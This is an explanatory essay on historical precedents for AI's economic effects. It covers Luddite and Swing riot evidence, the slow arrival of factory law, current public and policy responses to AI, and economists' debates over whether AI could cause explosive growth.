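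The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimates that a team of about ten with AI could handle much of the analysis for which the council had roughly 35 staff, EconoTimes reports. He also built a system that wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours, though he judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. But Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked at the council, built AI tools in two federal offices that helped to increase the demand for economists.

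The Budget Lab found little relation between the jobs where AI could save the most time and the jobs people used Claude for. People mostly used it for programming, followed by writing. Hospitals, banks and law firms adopted AI more slowly because of privacy rules and the risk of being sued. Radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, even though AI can already outperform them at some tasks.

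Forecasts based on what a technology could do have a poor record. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. In the 2010s Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could soon take over nearly half of American jobs, but as Deming and colleagues point out, that decade was one of the calmest for American jobs since 1880.

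Businesses may now be moving towards the uses of AI that matter most for employment. In the Budget Lab's first edition, a person stayed involved in the task in about half of conversations with the Claude chatbot. When companies built Claude into their own software, they fully delegated 77% of the tasks they used it for. In the payroll data, such delegation is associated with falling employment among young workers.

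## How did people and governments respond then, and how are they responding now?

Few British workers who lost out to machines in the 1810s could vote, and none could legally form a union. Some broke the machines. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking a capital crime. Parliament did not pass an effective factory law until 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. Voters and governments have responded to AI within a few years. But AI has spread much faster than the cotton mill did, so help may come too late for many people.

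### The Luddites

The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* traces the attacks to Nottinghamshire in 1811. They spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and flared up again until 1816. The attackers claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, but they wanted different things in different places:

- In Nottinghamshire, knitters made stockings on hand-worked frames, which many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. They wanted the hosiers to stop cutting pay and to stop using wide frames, which turned out cheap, inferior goods.
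- In Yorkshire, croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. They were highly skilled, and they wanted to get rid of the machines that could do their job.
- In Lancashire, handloom weavers, whose earnings were already falling, attacked mills with power looms.

In February 1812 a Nottingham magistrate, Robert Baker, explained the local attacks to the government. In many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work, and some hosiers had used this to pay less and undersell the others. Corn became scarce at the same time. Baker thought the attackers mainly resented the hosiers who underpaid. They seldom took other property, and once they returned some cloth that one of them had taken.

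Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so a strike could easily collapse if someone kept working. Breaking the frames guaranteed that work would stop. In the 1740s, Northumberland miners won a large pay rise after burning pithead machinery. Hobsbawm also argued that the Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery. That seems a little too strong, since Baker reported attacks on wide frames regardless of who owned them. The attackers in Yorkshire clearly did object to the machines themselves.

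Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, at a time when textiles employed up to a million people. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite. Many others may therefore have sympathised, but fear could also explain their silence. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatens informers with death.

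The 12,000 troops outnumbered the army that Wellington took to Portugal in 1808, although most of them were part-time soldiers. Frame-breakers already faced up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, by a large majority and over Lord Byron's objections. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Parliament went back to transportation at the end of 1813 and restored the death penalty in 1817.

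Workers had tried legal methods first. In 1808 Parliament rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage. The Luddites sent petitions as well as threats.

### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

A later wave of riots provides better evidence on whether machines caused unrest. Farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a hand-held flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold. From August 1830, labourers in southern and eastern England broke these machines and set fire to barns, often after sending letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

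Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers from before the riots for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, some offering a farm for sale or rent with its machine and others from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming and compared the result with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

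This difference doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Poverty or local politics might have affected both riots and machine purchases, and farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth needed something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection to riots, so they used soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. A parish's soil therefore partly determined whether it had a machine.

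A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

riots per recorded machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

That estimate looks far too high, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. But most threshing machines never appeared in the advertisements. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these (11%) had an advertisement for one. If there were about nine machines for each one recorded, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

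Parishes with light soil had not been more riotous before 1830, and they were similar to the others in population density, poor relief and the share of people working in farming. This makes the causal claim fairly convincing. It could still be wrong if something else in 1830, such as that year's wet summer, hit wheat districts harder.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Both results, which Caprettini and Voth treat as suggestive, fit the idea that people riot when they lose a livelihood and can't replace it.

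The courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19. Even so, Hobsbawm thinks the rioters probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the areas they reached. Some farmers left their machines outside for the crowd to break. Several magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

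### Bread, war and the vote

Many people at the time blamed their distress on something other than machines. In 1808, the weavers of Royton in Lancashire declared that the cause was the war with France, which was blocking trade.

*Explaining British Political Stability After 1832* (Davis and Feeney, 2017) builds on the historian Jack Goldstone's argument that unrest came mainly from population growth. Farm output could not keep up, so wheat prices rose by 60% between the 1740s and the 1780s, and by almost 40% more by the late 1820s. Goldstone thought industry eased the problem, because without factory jobs the extra people would have had even less work. The Swing riots support him up to a point, since they were worst in the south, which had little industry.

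But high food prices and war affected the whole country, so they can't easily explain why one parish rioted while a similar one nearby did not. They better explain the timing. Threshing machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but the great wave of riots came only in 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Machines seem to have influenced where people rioted more than when.

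Another objection is that riots were less frequent in the early 19th century than later, when wages were rising, which would make them a poor guide to how hard industrialisation was on people. PoliticsHome reports research in *Past & Present* that found a sharp increase in election violence between the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884. The election of 1885 had 27 riots and five deaths. However, politicians organised much of this violence, so it is weak evidence of economic hardship. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted political gatherings of all kinds, from meetings to street battles, and found a very large peak between 1830 and 1832. His count stops in 1834, so we can't tell from it whether the later decades were calmer.

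The lack of a vote probably made all these grievances more explosive. Age of Revolution's *Challenging law and order* describes protest as the main way ordinary people could make themselves heard. Even peaceful protest was dangerous. In 1819 troops attacked a crowd demanding parliamentary reform in Manchester and killed at least 11 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

### Sixty-two years to a factory law

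Parliament's first response to organised workers was to ban them. This table counts the years from 1771, when Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford:

| Law | Date | Years after 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination Acts ban unions | 1799–1800 | 28–29 |
| Repeal of the Combination Acts | 1824 | 53 |
| Reform Act | 1832 | 61 |
| Factory Act | 1833 | 62 |
| New Poor Law | 1834 | 63 |
| Old-age pensions | 1908 | 137 |
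| Unemployment insurance, in some trades | 1911 | 140 |
| Votes for nearly all men | 1918 | 147 |

Many workers went on strike after the 1824 repeal, so Parliament restricted unions again the next year. Unions could bargain over pay and hours, but many ordinary methods of running a strike remained illegal.

The Reform Act gave Manchester and Birmingham their own members of Parliament and extended the vote to about one man in five. Most workers still could not vote. Davis and Feeney think the Act defused a dangerous crisis, although they also credit industrial jobs and mass emigration for Britain's later stability. The Swing riots may have helped bring about reform. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

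The Factory Act of 1833, passed 62 years after the mill at Cromford was founded, barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. It worked mainly because it created four paid inspectors.

The 62-year lag depends on the choice of law and starting date. Parliament limited the hours of mill apprentices in 1802, 31 years after 1771, but it left enforcement to local magistrates and unpaid visitors, and mill owners largely ignored the rules. There was also little for a factory law to regulate in 1771. If the count starts around 1800, when mills were common in Lancashire, the 62-year lag falls to about 33 years.

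The new laws did much less for people who had lost their work. The New Poor Law made relief harsher. It was meant to restrict help for healthy adults to workhouses, and to keep conditions there worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Anger at this law helped to start Chartism, a mass movement that demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and pay for members of Parliament. Parliament rejected the movement's 1842 petition, which had more than three million signatures. Britain did not introduce state unemployment insurance until 1911, and even then it covered only a few trades, such as shipbuilding and construction.

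### Ballots, polls and an open letter

People who dislike AI now have legal ways to resist it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that almost all the results went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

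These votes are weak evidence of anger about lost jobs, because opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Each vote also applies to only one place, so a company can often build elsewhere, although a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can refuse.

National polls show wider unease. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults think so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in each. Neither result shows how much people would give up to slow AI down, and many people who worry about AI also use it.

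Transformer expects the backlash to fail anyway. It argues that the Luddites lost because far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost work, and that most people would similarly welcome cheaper legal advice even if it cost young lawyers their jobs. But it notes that AI threatens lawyers, writers and accountants, who have much more influence over politics and the media than the croppers of Yorkshire had.

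Economists have also called for action. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), published on 13 July, announced a statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, but it names no policies. Axios thinks this vagueness is how the organisers got Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen to sign the same text.

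John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the statement asks policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed government steering for destroying nuclear power. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that companies are already steering AI towards systems that replace people.

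Cochrane has a good point about invention, since no official in 1780 could have usefully directed the development of steam power. But the British government took sides on machines, using troops and hangings to defend them. The cotton industry also kept growing after 1833, so at least one early restriction on how owners used machines did not stop progress.

### Does a faster response make up for a faster technology?

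The European Union's AI Act is the nearest modern counterpart to the Factory Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It came into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied six months later. But the EU has postponed many of the Act's main duties, those for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Employers already use AI widely, and the models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five months after Claude Fable 5.

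The first of the postponed duties will take effect about five years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or about seven and a half years after GPT-3's in 2020. That is roughly eight to twelve times faster than the 62 years to the Factory Act. But AI wrote about a third of new software functions in America within two and a half years, while steam took 31 years to reach 23% of British steam and water power. On that rough comparison, AI is spreading at least twelve times as fast as steam did, so the law has at best kept pace.

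Even if help for workers speeds up as much as job losses do, it may not be enough, because careers have not become shorter. Suppose a trade has a million workers with careers of 40 years, so that 25,000 retire each year. If a machine eliminates the trade over 40 years and help arrives halfway through, 25,000 jobs disappear each year, and retirement can cover every loss as long as nobody new joins. If both the losses and the help come four times as fast, the trade disappears in ten years and help arrives after five. The machine then eliminates 100,000 jobs a year, and retirement covers only a quarter of them. By the time help arrives, 375,000 people have lost their jobs mid-career.

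Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of *We Must Act Now*, makes a similar argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement. He writes that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which benefits if people believe AI is powerful, though many signatories have no such connection.

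The case for optimism is that rich countries already had much of their response in place before the technology arrived. They have pensions, public health care or subsidised insurance, and unemployment benefits, so they don't need to invent them during a crisis. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let a society adopt productive machines while limiting the losses of the people they hurt. His results on the Swing riots fit this view, since machines led to less unrest where labourers could find work elsewhere.

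Workers now also have legal rights that the weavers lacked. American workers, for example, can join a union, though only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to one. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative thinks workers will need bargaining power to share in AI's gains, as they did during the Industrial Revolution.

These protections make losing a job much less dangerous than it was in 1830, but they suit short spells of unemployment better than the disappearance of an occupation. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which is long enough to look for a similar job but rarely long enough to train for a different one. The benefits also depend on past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim them. Yet AI's clearest effect on employment so far has been that firms hire fewer people in their early twenties.

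## Was the Industrial Revolution a break in the growth of the world economy, and could AI cause another?

Average income in the world perhaps doubled between antiquity and 1800, then rose more than thirtyfold by 2000, by far the largest rise in recorded history. Economists disagree about whether this was a sudden break or the latest stage of an acceleration that began thousands of years earlier. Forecasts based on past growth range from about 3% a year to a world economy that doubles within months, depending on how one extends the pattern. A better argument for explosive growth is that machines able to replace workers would remove one of the main limits on growth, though other limits might quickly take its place.

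### Six measures since 1000 BCE

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures of human welfare that go back about three thousand years and found six.

| Measure | How he built it | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Historians' likely range, drawn as a slowly rising line | 25 to 30 years | 36 years above the old peak by 2000 |
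| GDP per head | Brad DeLong's world estimates, in 1990 dollars | $90 to $200 | $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900, $6,539 in 2000 |
| Extreme poverty | Estimates from 1820 on, extended backwards as a smooth line | Nearly everyone | A minority by 2000 |
| Energy use per person | The historian Ian Morris's estimates for the leading regions of East and West | Very slow rise | Steep rise |
| War-making capacity | Morris's scores, which compare armies from different periods | Tiny differences | Enormous rise |
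| Democracy | Share of people living in countries that a political dataset counts as democracies | 0.69% in 1800, zero before | Steep rise |

DeLong's figures rise more steeply than most because he made a large allowance for new goods that price indices miss. In his study of welfare, Muehlhauser uses war-making as a stand-in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly passengers, and because military records survive unusually well.

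All six lines bend sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser dates the bend in many of the world figures to between 1800 and 1880, so most of the gains came after the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution. He assumes industrialisation was the main cause of the gains but thinks this could well be wrong.

Much of the flat stretch before 1800 is an assumption too. Nobody has world figures for life expectancy in 500 BCE, and real records would show dips during plagues and famines. The democracy line is exactly zero before 1800 only because the dataset starts that year. Morris's estimates leave out most of the world. Happiness and the quality of people's relationships are missing because nobody measured them until recently.

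Historians also dispute the poverty figures. In *More on Degrowth*, the economic historian Mark Koyama (2026) defends the usual estimate that about 90% of people were extremely poor before 1800. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue from wages, heights and death rates that the rise of capitalism after 1500 made people much worse off. Koyama calls their article "an effective polemic but not a serious piece of scholarship". If Sullivan and Hickel are right, some of the later gain was a recovery from an earlier decline.

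But the bend in incomes is too large to be an illusion. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, repeats an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that needs hardly any historical data. American income per head is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. At 2% a year, income takes about 230 years to grow a hundredfold. If it had always grown at that rate, Americans in the 1790s would have been on the edge of starvation, and nobody before them could have survived. So growth must have been far slower for most of history.

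No other event in Muehlhauser's data had a comparable effect. The Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population, by his estimate, and the Second World War about 3%, but neither changed the long-run trend in any of the six measures. The adoption of farming might have changed the trend, but it happened too early for records of this kind.

### Growth modes or one long acceleration?

Before 1800, extra output mostly fed a larger population, so total output could grow for centuries while average incomes stayed low and flat. Economists looking for very long-run patterns in growth therefore usually study total world output.

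In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the growth of the world economy as a series of a few modes, each with its own steady rate. By his estimates, output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial economy. The move to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are a tiny sample, and the pattern doesn't show what would cause a third.

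Michael Kremer had offered an explanation without any jumps in 1993:

1. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
3. The larger population has still more ideas.

If the rate of invention is proportional to the number of people, then

growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. On this model, if a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, it will grow by 0.5% a year once it reaches a billion. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The equation must therefore break down at some point, because it gives an infinite population on a definite date.

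Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits the idea, but four regions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in climate or in the animals available to farmers.

For Open Philanthropy in 2020, David Roodman fitted a related model to world output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks. In his central estimate, output becomes infinite in 2047, though he did not take that date literally.

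Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as a break, whereas in Kremer's account it was roughly what one would expect once the world had about a billion people. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted the doubling time of world output against its size and found the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on the earlier trend, though it calls this check very crude. English productivity growth began around 1600 and sped up gradually, which looks more like an acceleration than a jump.

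The early data are too poor to settle the question. For most of the world before 1800, researchers have to infer output largely from population estimates, which are themselves rough. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel concluded that history gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people often suppose. Roodman, in a comment on the essay, defended the use of formal models but admitted that with data this bad, they may offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

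The figures for recent decades are much more reliable, and they don't show continued acceleration. World output grew fastest in the 1960s and early 1970s and has grown more slowly since, even though the economy is now several times larger. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the slowdown to the demographic transition, in which families had fewer children as they got richer. Extra output then stopped leading to extra people, which broke Kremer's loop.

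Halperin thinks that expectations about future growth depend on whether one starts from the last 150 years in the richest countries or from the whole of human history. Growth in those countries has been steady at 2% a year, whereas over human history he estimates that the doubling time of world output fell from about 100,000 years to about 35. If Davidson is right about why the acceleration stopped, the longer record is a good guide only if something else can play the role that population growth once did.

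### How machines could take over from population growth

AI could take over that role if it could do people's work, because companies can build machines much faster than families can raise workers. In the basic growth equation, adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) = 1.26. Doubling them again requires twice as many new machines and adds another 26%.

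Now suppose machines can do every task. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build more of them:

growth = s / v − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, v is the value of the machines needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If s is 25%, v is 3 and d is 5%, which are plausible values for a rich country today, growth is 3.3% a year. That is hardly explosive. But if a dollar's worth of machines produced a dollar of output a year, and a tenth of them wore out each year, growth would be 15%. If 50 cents' worth were enough, it would be 40%. Automating all work would not therefore cause explosive growth by itself. The machines would also have to be cheap compared with what they produce.

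Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) answer "probably not" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, but agree that it is possible in theory. An enhanced version of a growth model that economists teach to undergraduates can produce explosive growth with harmless-looking numbers.

Growth could speed up further if AI also did research. Better technology would raise output, and some of the extra output would pay for more computers. These could run more AI researchers, which could improve technology faster still. This is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people, and it could make the growth rate keep rising instead of settling at a new level.

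But new ideas may get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of productivity takes three times as much research as the last. If the richer economy can fund four times as much research, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, and growth speeds up. If it can fund only twice as much, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long, and growth slows down. Nobody knows which case would apply to AI research, let alone to the whole economy.

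In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) shows that growth can also speed up simply because automation keeps getting cheaper. In the model, production requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Poorer countries go through the same acceleration after a fixed delay.

### Land then, labour now

Britain has already escaped one such limit. Its supply of land was fixed, but coal made land less important to production, and Bouscasse and colleagues think this explains much of Britain's later growth. Labour is now the hardest input to increase quickly, so replacing it with AI could have a similar effect.

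The comparison between AI replacing labour and coal replacing land is weaker than it looks, because labour has many more uses than land had. Coal could replace woodland and pasture because both had mainly supplied energy, but an AI system that replaces programmers may be useless for mending roofs or looking after toddlers. Some customers will also pay extra for a human therapist or waiter even if a machine can do the job.

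Britain also coped with its shortage of land partly by importing food grown on other countries' land, but the world as a whole can't import labour.

AI still depends on a lot of human work. For growth to stop depending on labour, AI would have to make up most of the economy and need few people anywhere in its supply chain, including mines, chip factories, building sites and power stations. Economists have hardly begun to measure how much labour that chain uses.

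Tracking the labour share would be one way to test the parallel. On Crafts's figures, land's share of British income fell by about three-fifths between 1770 and 1860. The same proportional fall would take the American labour share from about half of national income to about a fifth. The record low reached in 2026 is still far above that level.

Even if AI removed the limit that labour places on growth, growth might not become explosive, because electricity, raw materials or the time that experiments take could limit it instead. After coal had made land less important in Britain, growth in income per head settled at about 1% a year, because labour and the pace of invention still limited it.

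### What happens to the work AI can't do?

Jones thinks limits of this kind make growth of 30% a year very unlikely. When people get much better at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine. But farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, so even a large improvement in harvesting now adds very little to growth. Computing power per dollar rose by more than 30% a year for decades, but overall growth did not speed up.

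Suppose AI takes over tasks that occupy 80% of all working time and does them for almost nothing, while the remaining tasks need people as much as before. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, five times as many people will be doing them, so the economy can produce five times as much. It can't produce more than that until AI can do those tasks too. A fivefold rise would be enormous, but over 30 years it comes to only 5.5% a year. Over 15 years it would be 11% a year, and growth would then slow again.

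Some things don't improve much even when machines do all the work. Jones gives the example of travel. Driverless cars would save the driver's time, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might cause more traffic jams. Faster trips would require someone to invent a better way to travel. Research can be delayed too. An AI physicist that needed a bigger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for people to build one.

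Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That was reasonable when he reviewed Davidson's report, but it is much less convincing in 2026, when AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Even so, this progress would not shorten the time needed to build the collider.

Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal before such limits mattered. Expert advice is scarce and expensive, so people might want far more medicine, law, teaching and therapy if AI made them cheap. AI could also guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. These services need few new roads or factories, so they could grow quickly.

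He also pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million in goods and services a year, while the world average is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would raise output a hundredfold, and doing it in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. This example is less persuasive, because much of what the rich buy is the time of other people, such as cooks, nannies and builders, or a house in a place where only a few people can live. Robots might do the cooking and building, but they can't make room for everyone in those places.

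Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of turning to things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
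5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

They argue that all five assumptions must hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But they are probably not independent. AI that could do research well enough to satisfy the last assumption would also be good at finding ways to automate other work, and perhaps at stopping cyberattacks. The chance of all five holding could therefore be well above 17%.

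It is harder to guarantee that enough people would buy what the machines produced. If machines did most of the work, most of the income would go to their owners, and rich people usually save a larger share of their income than others do. Those savings could pay for more machines, but firms would buy them only if they expected to sell the extra output.

### What the precedent implies about growth rates

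People who expect explosive growth often argue that it has happened before. World output used to grow by about 0.3% a year, then by about 3%. Another tenfold rise would take growth to 30%.

Jones objects that such ratios depend too much on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03% a year, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points is much more certain. Growth rose by 2.7 points, and the same increase again would bring it to 5.7%.

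He also thinks people underestimate how fast 30% annual growth is. At that rate, income per head would rise about 700-fold in 25 years. Over all of history, American incomes have risen to about 100 times the starvation level, so a single generation would see an increase about seven times as large.

Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and could do so again. The other finds growth of 3% absurd, because it would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. The first economist was right. However, an economist who made the same argument in 1900 would have been wrong for well over a century, since American growth per head has stayed at about 2% a year. The example shows that a tenfold rise is possible, which is all Davidson wanted from it, but not that one is likely.

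Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings in a row, which would stop anyone from choosing a starting rate close to zero. But at 0.3% a year, two doublings take about 460 years, and world output probably did not grow at that rate for so long before 1800. His rule might therefore exclude the 0.3% rate that gives the tenfold rise.

Clancy compares the acceleration with how much growth normally varied from year to year. Average growth in a farming economy was close to zero, so one good harvest could easily lift a year's growth to ten times the average. People in 1700 had therefore already lived through many years of growth at modern rates, but it didn't last until the Industrial Revolution. Few people today have lived through growth at ten times the current average. Guyana's economy grew by about 60% in 2022 as its offshore oilfields expanded, but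 such cases are rare and no large rich country comes close.

Clancy measures the variation by its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a year's growth from the average. Suppose growth in the old economy had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and the average rose by 1 point, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If growth in a modern economy has a standard deviation of 3 points, an equivalent rise is 0.75 points, which would take average growth from 2% to 2.75%. With real data, Clancy gets about 2.8% a year for the richest economies.

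Growth of 2.8% would double incomes in 25 years, instead of 35 years at 2%. After a generation, people would be about a fifth richer than with 2% growth. That would be a great achievement, but most people would probably not notice anything unusual in any one year.

The 2.8% estimate may be too low for two reasons. Some of the variation in medieval figures must be error, because the records are patchy. If the true variation was smaller, the Industrial Revolution was a bigger change in comparison, and the estimate should be higher. Clancy also measures British growth only up to 1850–1913, when it was 1.02%, but growth in the leading economies later rose to 2%. Including that later rise would double the acceleration and, by the same scaling, give roughly 3.6%.

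Using fifty-year averages instead of single years would make the Industrial Revolution look much more dramatic, because good and bad years would cancel out. But if averaging reduced the variation in both periods by the same factor, the answer would still be 2.8%.

The more serious reply is that variation caused by harvests and wars has no bearing on how fast machines could build more machines. Clancy argues convincingly against treating the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a tenfold acceleration, but does not show that machines building machines could not produce one.

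The past acceleration may also be hard to repeat. Much of the improvement in long-run growth since the 18th century seems to have come from economies shrinking less often and by less, rather than from faster growth in good years. Rich economies now rarely shrink, so a new acceleration would have to come from much faster growth in good years.

### Forecasts for 2030

In October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that American output approaches $44 trillion by 2030 in one of the company's internal models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) puts current output at just over $30 trillion and reports that Clark's figure assumes continued technical progress. Clark admitted that the figure sounded very exaggerated. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and such a forecast could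 help attract buyers.

The company has also published less dramatic scenarios. The economist Diane Coyle, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), gives their growth rates as 2.4% a year in the "modest" case, 5.4% in the "substantial" case and 15.4% in the "extreme" one. The table shows what American GDP would be in 2030 at several growth rates, starting from $30 trillion and assuming that each rate holds for four years.

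| Scenario | Growth a year | US GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run American rate per head | 2% | $32.5 trillion |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 2.4% | $33.0 trillion |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | $35–36.5 trillion |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 5.4% | $37.0 trillion |
| Clark's figure | about 10% | $44 trillion |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4% | $53.2 trillion |
| Explosive growth | 30% | $85.7 trillion |

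If Clark's $44 trillion includes inflation of 2.5% a year, real growth would be about 7% instead of 10%. Moll and Imas offer 4–5% growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, not as a forecast. Growth would probably rise gradually, so their range is likely too high for 2030.

Coyle objects that studies of AI and growth concentrate on how much more the economy could produce and rarely address what people would want the extra output for. That omission is serious in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work. Unless governments or owners shared the gains, many potential customers would have less to spend while the economy produced much more.

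Some people in the AI industry expect even faster growth. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10% to 15% a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and of 30% or more by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They suggest that people who see AI transform their own work may assume that the rest of the economy is changing just as fast. To avoid this mistake, they recommend first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling our income by then would take growth of only 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase would take 16.6%. They have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year up to 2033.

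Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research.

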